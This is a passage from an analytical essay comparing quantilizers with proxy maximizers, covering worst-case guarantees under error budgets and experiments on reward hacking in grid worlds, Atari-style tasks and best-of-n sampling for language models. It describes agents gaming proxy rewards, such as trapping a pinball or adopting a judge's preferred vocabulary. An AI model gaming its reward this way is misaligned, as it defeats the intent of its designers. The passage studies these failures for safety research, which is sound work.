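The maximizer doesn't Pareto-dominate the quantilizer either, nor does any other lottery. A lottery that did at least as well as the quantilizer under every V in the set would also guarantee at least 7.5, and only the quantilizer does.

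### When losses have a limit, and when errors run both ways

The assumption that V never exceeds U is slightly stronger than necessary. The designers could instead assume that the average absolute error is at most C. The worst case would stay the same, because an adversary gains nothing from errors that make V higher than U. But if the designers limit only the net average error, so that errors in opposite directions can cancel, the result is very different. Carey works out two such cases.

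In one, V can exceed U by any amount on an action but can fall short of it by only a limited amount, say 3. The adversary can then make a8, a9 and a10 each 3 worse than their U scores, and keep the net average shortfall within its limit by making a1 much better. The 0.3-quantilizer guarantees 9 − 3 = 6, while always taking a10 guarantees 10 − 3 = 7. Sampling from the base distribution guarantees 5.05, because the limit on the net average applies to it directly. In this case no lottery guarantees more than the better of maximizing U and sampling from the base distribution. For the ten actions, maximizing is better as long as the most V can fall short on a single action is below 4.95.

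If each action's shortfall is capped, the maximizer can have a better guarantee than the quantilizer, even if V never exceeds U. With a budget of 0.45 and no single shortfall above 2, always taking a10 guarantees a V of at least 8, and no lottery guarantees more. The 0.3-quantilizer has the better guarantee only when a single shortfall can exceed 2.5.

In Carey's other case, errors are unlimited in both directions. Suppose a10 is worth 1,000 less than its proxy score and a1 is worth 1,000 more. The errors cancel under the base distribution D, but the 0.3-quantilizer never takes a1, so it averages 9 − 333 = −324. Any lottery that differs from D takes some actions more often than D does and others less often, so an adversary can choose errors that make its expected true utility as low as the adversary likes. Only imitation, sampling from D unchanged, has any guarantee, which is still 5.05.

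Carey thinks this last case best describes a fully general, autonomous agent, because human actions can have far-reaching consequences, good and bad, that nobody has put into U. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor herself found a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 40 and the other half a hidden harm of 40. The average effect is zero, but the guarantee counts only the harms, so C is 20. The base distribution's guarantee is then 5.5 − 20 = −14.5, although its actual average is 5.5. By selecting on U, a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits that offset them.

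For narrower tasks, Carey thinks Taylor's assumption may be reasonable if several conditions hold. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough. People must have expressed everything important either in U or in what they demonstrated, and the agent must not make hugely beneficial side effects rarer. U must also rise steeply enough at the top to make departing from imitation worthwhile. Imitation has a drawback too, since Carey expects it to produce systems that think faster than people but no better.

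### Other measures of closeness

A limit on the average error and a limit on the largest error are two members of a family. The essay on infrafunctions that describes the "standard objection" to randomizing proves a theorem about the whole family. (An infrafunction scores a lottery by its lowest expected value over a set of utility functions.) The designers choose an exponent k of at least 1 and assume that

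(Σ D(a) × |U(a) − V(a)|^k)^(1/k) ≤ ε.

With k = 1 this is the average size of the error. With k = 2 it is the root-mean-square error, which counts one large error more heavily than several small ones, and as k grows it approaches the largest error. The theorem gives the lottery with the best guarantee as

P(a) ∝ D(a) × max(U(a) − b, 0)^(k − 1),

where b is a threshold that depends on ε. If k = 1, every action above the threshold keeps its base probability, scaled up by the same factor, and the agent is a quantilizer. If k = 2, an action's probability is also proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. For very large k, nearly all the probability goes to the top action that D allows.

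The threshold b is the guarantee, and we can find it by cutting scores down to a level as before. The table sets ε in each row to exactly the amount needed to cut the top three scores to 7.5.

| Limit on the error | P(a8) | P(a9) | P(a10) | Expected U | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Root-mean-square of 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 9.44 | 7.5 |
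| Largest of 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 7.5 |

In the middle row, the 0.3-quantilizer would guarantee about 7.29 and the maximizer about 7.04. So a quantilizer is optimal only if designers know the average size of the error and nothing about how it is spread. If they can also rule out very large errors, they should put more probability on the top-ranked actions.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies a relative of the middle row to reinforcement learning. It assumes that U and V have a known correlation r across the situations that a reference policy visits. We can apply its bound to the ten actions, with D as the reference. The paper proves that a policy's improvement in V over the reference, in standard deviations of V, is at least

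r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²),

where z is the policy's improvement in U, in standard deviations of U, and χ² measures how far the policy departs from the reference. With r = 0.9, the 0.3-quantilizer is certain to improve on the base distribution by about 0.70 standard deviations and the maximizer by about 0.29. Errors can go in both directions here, as in the case where only imitation is safe, but the fixed correlation and standard deviation limit their size. The bound fails for policies that reach situations the reference never visits.

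Developers of language models often use a rule from outside this family. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) models such training as multiplying each output's base probability by e^(βU), where β sets the strength of the optimization. The essay on infrafunctions leaves open what kind of error would make exponential weighting the best response. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) claims that nearly every rule for restraining an agent, including exponential weighting, is optimal against some worst case. If so, a quantilizer's optimality against a worst case is little reason to prefer it. Its defenders also have to argue that a limit on the average error is what designers actually know.

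### Cutting off the very top

Instead of a single proxy score, Gillen gives each policy a probability distribution over how valuable it might be. This distribution can be narrow for familiar policies and wide for strange ones. The designers also know a limit on how badly these distributions predict true utility, on average, for policies drawn from the base distribution. Gillen searches for the lottery over policies with the best worst case. This lottery is a quantilizer in some of the toy examples, but in others it leaves out the policies with the highest estimated value because their estimates are too noisy.

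Gillen measures prediction errors by their log-probability, but a simpler measure shows the effect. Suppose U is much less reliable for a10, so that a shortfall there uses up only a tenth as much of the budget as the same shortfall on any other action. With C = 0.45, the adversary can then put a shortfall of 45 on a10, which lowers the 0.3-quantilizer's guarantee from 7.5 to 9 − 15 = −6. The best lottery gives a7, a8 and a9 a probability of about 0.32 each and a10 only 0.03, and guarantees about 6.6. As U becomes less reliable for a10, the probability that the best lottery gives a10 approaches zero.

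This partly explains why quantilizers don't also exclude the most extreme actions. An ordinary quantilizer includes them because its designers assume the harm from errors is proportional to base probability, at the same rate for every action. If they have reason to trust U less at the top of its range, the agent should avoid the top, but it still randomizes over the rest.

### Several decisions in a row

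The guarantee covers a single choice. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games, and the ratio R explains why. Suppose the agent chooses from the ten actions twice and the total U is the sum of the two scores. If it 0.3-quantilizes each time, its expected total is 18, but some pairs of actions are 1/0.3² = 11.1 times as likely as under the base distribution. After ten such decisions, some sequences are about 169,000 times as likely.

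This doesn't matter if the shortfalls of the two choices add up, because the expected total shortfall is then at most 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the guarantee is 15. But the harm may come from a combination of the two choices. If the designers know only that the average shortfall of a pair is at most 0.9, the guarantee falls to 18 − 0.9 × 11.1 = 8. Quantilizing over whole pairs gives a better guarantee. The top 30 per cent of pairs have an expected total of 15.8 and a ratio of 3.33, so the guarantee is 15.8 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 12.8.

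Taylor gives an example of harm that comes only from a combination of actions. An AI system buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the resulting file as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but some sequence of them would spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Her point is that designers who assume a sequence's cost is the sum of its trades' costs will consider this one nearly harmless. She doesn't suggest that a quantilizer would produce the sequence by quantilizing each trade separately.

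An agent can't rank every possible plan in advance, so Gillen proposes sampling a plan one step at a time. The probabilities for each step come from a quantilizer over whole plans, conditional on the steps already sampled. A commenter doubts that this helps much in practice, because plans rarely split exactly into parts that an agent can sample separately.

### Where C comes from

All these numbers depend on C, which someone has to supply. Carey argues that we can assume C is limited because designers may forget some failures when they write U, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is a reason to expect C to be modest for human-like actions, but it doesn't provide a figure.

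Gillen suggests measuring the average shortfall. The designers set aside some actions whose true values they have checked, compare those values with the proxy's predictions, and use a statistical inequality to turn the observed error into an upper limit. They can also use theoretical limits on a trained model's error on new data, but these are loose. Gillen cites one that limits the error of a handwritten-digit classifier to about 16 per cent, when the actual error was about 1.8 per cent. A limit that is too high makes the agent too cautious. If the true average shortfall in the ten-action example were 0.045, but the designers could prove only that it was at most 0.45, they would choose the 0.3-quantilizer, although with the correct figure always taking a10 would guarantee 9.55.

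Designers can also underestimate C when they measure it. Suppose one action in a thousand has a shortfall of 450 and the rest have none, so that the average is 0.45. If the designers sample 100 actions from the base distribution, there is a 90 per cent chance that they will see no bad action and measure an average error of zero. Statistical inequalities can correct for this only if the designers already know something about how large or how variable the errors can be. The *AISC team report* adds that the best actions usually lie where designers have little data, so an agent always relies heavily on prior assumptions about the proxy's reliability.

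Dandapanthula and colleagues model this problem with a language model that almost always gives a good output but has a small probability of giving one of many bad ones, which an automated judge mistakenly scores higher. Experts label a sample of outputs, and the developers correct the judge's score for every output in the sample. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs with a combined probability of 0.1 per cent. The paper's theorem implies that even after experts labelled 71,000 of the model's own outputs, there would be at least a 95 per cent chance that enough bad outputs remained uncorrected for strong optimization to find them. About 1,500 labels would be enough if the developers sampled from a distribution designed to cover the outputs that optimization might favour. To construct that distribution, they would have to assume that the true reward is close to the judge's, which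 Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge "typically cannot be verified".

A quantilizer does well in this model even if nobody corrects the judge. If the judge overrates each bad output by 2, the average shortfall is 0.002, and a 0.1-quantilizer's expected shortfall is at most ten times that, or 0.02. A maximizer always picks a bad output, so its shortfall is 2. A small C therefore doesn't rule out a disastrous maximizer, but it does limit a quantilizer's expected shortfall, even if nobody has found the bad outputs. But the developers need to know that C is small, which is hard to establish by sampling.

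The need for C may be one reason *Quantilization*, a page in an online index of alignment writing, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Without a reliable C, designers have to choose q by judgment. Demski and Garrabrant compare q to a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the ten-action example, expected U keeps rising as q falls to 0.1, but the guarantee peaks at q = 0.3. Designers who watch only U would see no reason to stop at 0.3. A commenter on Gillen's post expects designers will always be tempted to let an agent optimize a little more. Gillen hopes the temptation will be weaker if a measured error limit, rather than someone's preference, determines q.

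## Experiments that measure the proxy and the true score together

The examples so far assume values for V. Experimenters can approximate V with a second score that they trust more than the proxy, U. The agent optimizes U without access to the second score, and the experimenters then compare hard and soft optimizers on both scores.

### Quantilizers on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test. An agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles and receives a reward at every step. The observed reward is U and the true reward is V. One tile has a faulty sensor that shows a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles, which give a true reward of 0.9 that the agent observes correctly. Empty tiles give 0.1.

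The experiment compared a quantilizer with two agents that learn by trial and error. Q-learning estimates how much reward each move will lead to and takes the move with the highest estimate, but here it moved at random 10 per cent of the time. Softmax Q-learning always picks its moves at random, but is more likely to pick those with higher estimates. The quantilizer explores the whole grid, picks a random tile whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stays there. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

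| Agent | U, one goal tile | V, one goal tile | U, four goal tiles | V, four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers got the most true reward in every setting. Some also got more observed reward than Q-learning. This doesn't contradict the proof that randomizing does worse as measured by U, because Q-learning also made random moves, which kept taking it off the faulty tile. A strict maximizer would have stayed there and observed a reward of 1 at every step.

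No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds allow the same tiles. An exact quantilizer would average a V of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The measured averages are close to these values with two goal tiles (0.50 to 0.62) and with four. With one goal tile they are lower and vary widely, so those agents can't have been choosing evenly between the goal and the faulty tile. The averages also hide a split between runs, because each quantilizer chooses a tile once and stays there, getting either about 0.9 per step or almost nothing.

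Everitt and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound. Suppose a fraction f of the states have faulty rewards, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least a fraction 1 − t of the states reach any given reward t between 0 and 1. A quantilizer with threshold t then picks a faulty state with probability at most f/(1 − t), and otherwise gets at least t, so its expected true reward per step is at least

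t × (1 − f/(1 − t)).

If f is the fraction of faulty states, the best threshold is 1 − √f, which guarantees (1 − √f)². When 0.1 per cent of the states are faulty, the guarantee is about 0.94 out of a possible 1. The experimental grid doesn't meet the condition on high rewards, because most of its tiles give only 0.1. With one faulty tile in 25, the guarantee would be 0.64, far more than any quantilizer got with one goal tile.

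Randomizing is not enough by itself. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state worth almost 1, and all the others lead to a faulty state that shows a score of 1 but is worth 0. Softmax chooses among actions, so with many actions it nearly always ends up in the faulty state. A quantilizer that chooses among states avoids the faulty one half the time. Its advantage comes from using a base distribution that is uniform over states. If it sampled uniformly from the top-ranked actions, it would do as badly as softmax.

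### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people performing them as the base distribution. The quantilizer was a neural network that imitated only the top fraction q of the recordings, ranked by U. Carey compared it with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized U.

| Task | Proxy U | True score V |
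|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Minus 1 for every step taken |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Time before the episode ends plus distance travelled |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

The reinforcement learning agents got high proxy scores and low true scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers had higher true scores than these agents in all three tasks.

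The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation than against the maximizer. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but those with larger q did not improve on it much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true when the baseline is the maximizer but not, in general, when it is the imitator.

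Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks in which V can never exceed U, as Taylor's guarantee assumes, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey notes that the networks learn from a limited sample of human play and only approximate the top slice. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't even raise the proxy score consistently, which suggests that the approximation was poor and makes the result weak evidence about quantilizing itself.

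### How often harder optimization lowers the true score

Everitt et al. and Carey deliberately built a flaw into each proxy, so their results don't show how often maximizing a proxy backfires. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman et al. (2024) estimated how often it does in many small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as V, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to V and others nearly unrelated to it. They then trained agents on each proxy at 27 optimization strengths.

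V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. In the other 80.7 per cent, the strongest optimization scored at least as high on V as any weaker setting, so the maximizer was usually the best choice even by the true score. Both percentages depend on how the experimenters drew the rewards, and the proxies that designers actually use are not random blends.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points fill a shape with flat faces. U and V each increase in some direction across this shape. For example, suppose the possible points (x, y) satisfy 2x + y ≤ 6, with neither coordinate below 0, and let V = x and U = x + y. An agent that starts at (0, 0) and raises U as fast as it can moves diagonally to (2, 2), and V rises from 0 to 2. There it meets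 the boundary and can raise U further only by moving along the edge to (0, 6), which raises U from 4 to 6 but lowers V from 2 to 0.

This picture leads to a rule for stopping early. If the designers know that the directions of U and V differ by at most an angle θ, the agent should stop when the gain in U per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest slope of U. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the steepest slope is √2, so the cut-off is 1. Along the edge, U gains only about 0.45 per unit of distance, so the agent stops at (2, 2).

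Stopping there is right if V = x. But y's direction is also 45 degrees from U's, and if V = y, the agent gets 2 by stopping instead of 6 by continuing. When Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule, it prevented every fall in V but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. Choosing a quantilizer for its guarantee involves a similar trade-off.

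Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known measurements for language models in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They optimized a language model against a reward model trained on data from a "gold standard" reward function, which served as V. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, V rose and then fell, and it fell less when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

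### Best-of-n sampling compared with quantilizing

Much of the recent evidence concerns best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n outputs and the developers keep the one with the highest U. Suppose we rank all possible outputs by U and write u for an output's percentile as a number from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, best-of-n makes an output at percentile u

n × u^(n − 1)

times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/n makes every output in its top slice n times as likely, and neither method exceeds a factor of n.

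Unlike the 0.1-quantilizer, best-of-10 sometimes returns an output from below the top 10 per cent. This happens about 35 per cent of the time, as with the ten draws from the ten actions. The average percentile of its outputs is 91, against 95 for the quantilizer. Best-of-10 has a 9.6 per cent chance of returning an output from the top 1 per cent, and the quantilizer has a 10 per cent chance, so an error confined to the highest-scoring outputs harms both about equally. Both have the same largest ratio to the base distribution, but the quantilizer has the higher expected U, so its worst-case guarantee is better.

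The comparison between best-of-10 and a quantilizer can change under another measure of distance from the base distribution. Developers often use a penalty based on KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and base probabilities. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as developers relax this penalty. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the 0.1-quantilizer. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1.4 would need a q of about 0.25, and its average percentile would be 88, compared with about 91 for best-of-10.

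*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example that we can use to compare best-of-n and the quantilizer by V. U is the output's percentile, u, and V is u^12 × (1 − u), rescaled so that its highest value is 1. V rises with U up to about the 92nd percentile and then drops to 0 at the top. The paper gives a formula for best-of-n's expected V, and we can find the quantilizer's by averaging V over the top 1/n of outputs.

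| n | Expected V of best-of-n | Expected V of the 1/n-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

A maximizer gets the highest U and a V of 0. The quantilizer's expected V peaks at 0.80, when q is about 0.135. Best-of-n peaks at only 0.68, when n is 12 or 13, because it returns more outputs from the lower percentiles, where V is small. When n is large, this wider spread helps best-of-n, because it still sometimes returns an output from below the region where U is misleading.

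Whether best-of-80 counts as reward hacking here depends on the definition. Khalaf and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs once V falls as optimization increases, and best-of-80 is well past that point. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. In its traffic example, the proxy is the cars' average speed, the true reward reflects commute times, and an agent is reward hacking if it does worse than typical human driving on the true reward. By this definition best-of-80 is not reward hacking, because its V of 0.32 is above the base distribution's 0.19.

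### Best-of-n in language models

Khalaf and colleagues ran their main experiment on responses from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. For the true utility V, they used scores from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. For the proxy U, they trained much smaller reward models to predict which of two responses AlpacaRM scores higher. They trained each proxy on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either with clean labels or with 25 per cent label noise to simulate disagreement between people.

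As n grew, the expected V of best-of-n changed differently for different proxies. For some it rose and then fell, especially when the labels were noisy or the training data scarce. For others it fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1, which ignores U and samples from the base model. For a few it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n. The task, the language model and the stand-in were the same in every case, so small changes in how developers train a proxy can determine whether hard optimization, soft optimization or none gives the highest V.

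They also tested soft best-of-n, which generates n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities that increase with U. A single parameter controls how strongly it favours high U. With a well-chosen parameter, it reached the highest V that best-of-n achieved, and V then stayed almost level as n increased. This advantage is limited because finding that parameter required true scores, and developers who have true scores can also find the best n for ordinary best-of-n.

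Khalaf and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post to isolate the effect of errors in U among the highest-scoring summaries. They reversed the order of those summaries and set U equal to V for the rest. Even when they reversed only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a tuned parameter had about 10 per cent higher expected V than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

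Their method for finding the best n relies on a theorem that V changes direction at most once as n increases. The theorem covers every bounded, non-negative true score, which seems too broad. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its percentile is between 40 and 60 or between 99.9 and 99.99, and 0 otherwise. The expected V of best-of-n is then about 0.20 at n = 1, 0.015 at n = 10, 0.54 at n = 1,000 and almost zero at n = 100,000. V changes direction more than once here, so developers who stop at the first peak may miss a higher one.

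In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used a stand-in for the true score that is easier to trust. They had language models answer school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. V was whether the answer was correct, and U was the score from the OASST reward model. As n increased, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while U stayed high.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n's expected error is at most ε × √n, where ε is the root-mean-square difference between U and V under the base distribution. The bound holds because best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A 1/n-quantilizer has the same property, so the bound applies to it too. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, the limit is 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.5 at n = 100. They also construct cases in which best-of-n's loss grows at roughly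 this rate.

Huang and colleagues' alternative weights outputs by how far U exceeds a threshold, which was the optimal rule for the ten actions under a limit on the root-mean-square error. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose with n and then levelled off instead of falling. In best-of-n, n determines both how much computing the developers use and how hard they optimize. The alternative separates the two, so generating more outputs brings the result closer to the intended distribution without optimizing U any harder.

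A quantilizer can do the same. Developers could generate 1,000 outputs and pick one at random from the top 100. Generating 10,000 and picking from the top 1,000 would only approximate the 0.1-quantilizer more closely. Neither Khalaf and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested this rule, so their results support softer selection in general but don't show that quantilizing is the best form of it.

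### The stand-in is also a proxy

When the stand-in is another learned model, an experiment can detect only the errors that the stand-in doesn't share with the proxy. In Khalaf and colleagues' main experiment, the proxies learned from AlpacaRM's judgments. If AlpacaRM overrates a certain style of response, the proxies will probably learn to overrate it too, and both scores will rise as best-of-n selects for it. The measured V might then improve while people like the responses less. GSM8K avoids this problem because a correct answer doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but few of the tasks that worry designers have answers this easy to check.

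*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also uses a model, here a more expert one, as the stand-in for the true score. A proxy that learned only to predict the expert's numerical scores was much less robust than one that also learned from the expert's written feedback. In every round of training, the language model over-optimized the numbers-only proxy within 200 steps, even though updates between rounds brought the proxy back into line with the expert. These results show how quickly U and the expert's score can diverge, but not whether the expert's score is right.

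The choice of stand-in can also decide whether a change counts as an improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which an automated judge assessed a language model's reasons for reporting defects. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision, the share of its reported defects that were real, did not change. The paper recommends that researchers state exactly what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as the true reward.

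Even with a perfect stand-in for the true score, designers couldn't learn from one task how hard to optimize in another. In Khalaf and colleagues' toy example, V peaks near the 92nd percentile and best-of-n works best when n is 12 or 13. If we replace the exponent 12 with 50, V peaks near the 98th percentile and the best n is about 50. Using n = 12 in this second task would yield about 62 per cent of the V from the best n, and using n = 50 in the original task would yield about 64 per cent.

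## Where alignment arguments change the sense of "dominated"

In the experiments, softer optimizers sometimes got higher true scores than harder ones and sometimes got lower ones. No argument about U alone could have shown which would happen. People who argue about quantilizers often start from a claim that is correct in one sense of "dominated" and then draw a conclusion that uses another sense, or a conclusion about what is better or safer. The table lists four such inferences against quantilizers, then three in their favour, with the premise each one needs.

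| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Lower in expected U, so dominated | The alternative has at least as high a U in every state |
| The agent ranks actions by U, so U is what it prefers | The agent also judges its own way of choosing by U |
| Worse by the agent's preferences, so worse for the designers | U and V put the two choices in the same order |
| Some option is better, so the proxy maximizer is better | The better option is the one with the highest U |
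| Not dominated by the maximizer, so undominated | No other action or lottery dominates it either |
| Undominated, so better | The designers have weights or a decision rule that puts the quantilizer first |
| Guaranteed under a budget, so safe | The budget is correct and the guaranteed result is acceptable |

### Steps against quantilizers

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* shifts from one sense of "dominated" to another within a few lines. Someone who values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple can trade an apple for a coin toss that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails. Yudkowsky calls refusing this trade "a dominated strategy". He is right, because the toss pays the equivalent of 2 apples on heads and 1.5 on tails, both more than the one apple given up. He then introduces probabilities and recommends the same trade for its higher expected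 value, which is 1.75 apples if the coin is fair.

If tails gave only one plum, the trade's expected value would be 1.25 apples, and an expected utility maximizer would still trade. But someone who kept the apple would be better off if the coin landed tails, so keeping it would no longer be dominated state by state. Calling a quantilizer dominated because its expected U is lower makes the case for maximizing sound independent of the agent's beliefs, but when actions have uncertain results, the case depends on those beliefs.

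The next step treats U as the agent's preferences rather than just a way to rank actions. In the "standard objection" to randomizing, the essay on infrafunctions describes an agent that sometimes takes actions that aren't optimal "according to its utility function". The word "its" implies that the utility function represents what the agent wants. MIRI also writes of "the quantilizer's expected utility" when it discusses delegation. A quantilizer does use U, but a school that admits applicants by lottery from the top tenth of exam scores also uses the scores, and we wouldn't infer that the school wants the highest scorer and fails to admit them.

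Inferring preferences from behaviour doesn't supply the missing premise. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as a fixed budget allows. If Robert succeeds, his spending will look as if he put a consistent price on a life. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between. A price of $510,000 then fits his choices as well as $590,000 does, and he may never have thought of a price at all. An observer who inferred the 0.3-quantilizer's preferences from its choices would not arrive at U, because two-thirds of those choices are mistakes according to U.

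Even if U describes what the agent prefers, the designers may prefer something else. Icard writes that assessing actions by their expected utilities "renders randomization useless", given probabilities for the possible states. This is the averaging proof again. Icard explicitly assumes that the utility function measures how good each outcome is, which lets the proof settle the whole decision. Under that assumption, U and V are the same function. Applying the conclusion to quantilizers requires the same assumption, but Taylor designed quantilizers for cases in which it fails.

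*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* by Yudkowsky quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that for any randomized method there is generally a nonrandomized one that "delivers better performance but requires more thought". Yudkowsky applies this to a prediction algorithm, where better performance means fewer mistakes. With a quantilizer, performance could mean U or V, and a higher U doesn't imply a higher V.

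Critics can avoid that problem by applying the averaging proof to V directly, but then the option that does best may not be the one the proxy maximizer takes. In a compact version of the proof that Yudkowsky endorses, a reader called Nominull argues that "at least one point in that distribution" does as well as the average. This is also true of V, but when a10 has a hidden flaw with probability 0.1, that point is a9. The proxy maximizer takes a10, which has the lowest expected V of the three actions in the slice.

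To find the better option, the designers would have to learn that a10 is the suspect action, which is the thought that Jaynes says the nonrandomized method requires. If they can learn this, they should take a9 instead of quantilizing. If they can't, the existence of a better action somewhere in the slice gives them no reason to trust the one at the top.

### Steps in favour of quantilizers

Defenders of quantilizers often begin by pointing out that the top action could be a disaster. *Mild optimization*, a reference page about agents that don't optimize harder than a task needs, contrasts a quantilizer with an agent that aims for "one single high-utility outcome which the adversary could then make very bad". That possibility shows only that the maximizer doesn't dominate the quantilizer. The action a9 still dominated the quantilizer when U and B10 were the only candidate utilities.

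The page's full argument supplies the premise, because its adversary can spoil any outcome that is improbable under the status quo, not just the top-ranked one. A defender who repeats only the first half of the argument, that the maximizer's favourite plan might be terrible, leaves the premise out. The subtitle of Taylor's paper, *A Safer Alternative to Maximizers*, also mentions only maximizers, although its theorem covers every lottery that stays within the caps on probability.

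"Undominated" can't mean "better". The maximizer, which always takes a10, is also undominated whenever U is a candidate, and the maximizer and the quantilizer can't each be better than the other. The essay on infrafunctions has a stronger result. It calls quantilizing "the optimal response" to a certain kind of error in U, meaning that quantilizing has the best worst case. Taking "optimal" to mean that the quantilizer will score higher by V assumes that something close to the worst case will happen.

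Yudkowsky's essay on the weighted majority algorithm is a long warning against this kind of reading. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm halves the weight of each expert that makes a mistake. The plain version predicts whatever the heavier side predicts. A randomized version picks each side with a probability proportional to its weight. If the best expert makes m mistakes, then the number of mistakes is at most

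The plain version gives 2.41 × (m + log₂ n), and the randomized one gives 1.39 × m + 2 × ln n on average.

With 16 experts and a best expert who makes 10 mistakes, these limits are about 34 and 19. Yudkowsky argues that the smaller limit for the randomized version doesn't imply fewer mistakes, since in practice both versions might make exactly 8. The smaller limit depends on assuming a hostile environment that can anticipate everything the plain version does but can't see the random numbers. If the environment gets a copy of those numbers, the proof of the smaller limit fails. Yudkowsky predicts that the plain version will do better on real problems, where the environment usually can't anticipate the algorithm's choices, provided that some of the experts do better than chance.

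The quantilizer's guarantee similarly assumes that the adversary knows the lottery but not the draw. Under that assumption, the 0.3-quantilizer guarantees 7.5 with a budget of 0.45. An adversary who knew the draw could put the whole shortfall of 4.5 on whichever action was drawn. The quantilizer would then average 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, less than the 5.5 from always taking a10.

Defenders of quantilizers have a better answer to this than defenders of the randomized algorithm do. V is fixed before the agent draws an action, even though nobody knows it, so the shortfall can't shift to whichever action is drawn. The shortfall can also fall on the maximizer's top-ranked action without anyone predicting its choice, since an action can rank first because U overrates it. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the guarantee doesn't settle it.

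The remaining step in the argument is from the guarantee on expected cost to safety. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper says that the base distribution directs a quantilizer toward "safer and more predictable strategies". The theorem behind this limits the quantilizer's expected cost to a multiple of the base distribution's, so the limit is high if the base distribution's expected cost is high. Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A 0.01-quantilizer may then cause one with a probability of up to 10 per cent. For a 0.1-quantilizer the limit is 1 per cent, which might be tolerable for a single decision. If each of 100 independent decisions carried that 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent.

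MIRI warns that quantilization is "not a magic bullet". *Mild optimization* treats it as one layer of protection among several, and advises designers to make every other part of the system as free of flaws as they can. It adds that even a safe quantilizer will tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable given the status quo.

### Would a quantilizer rewrite itself?

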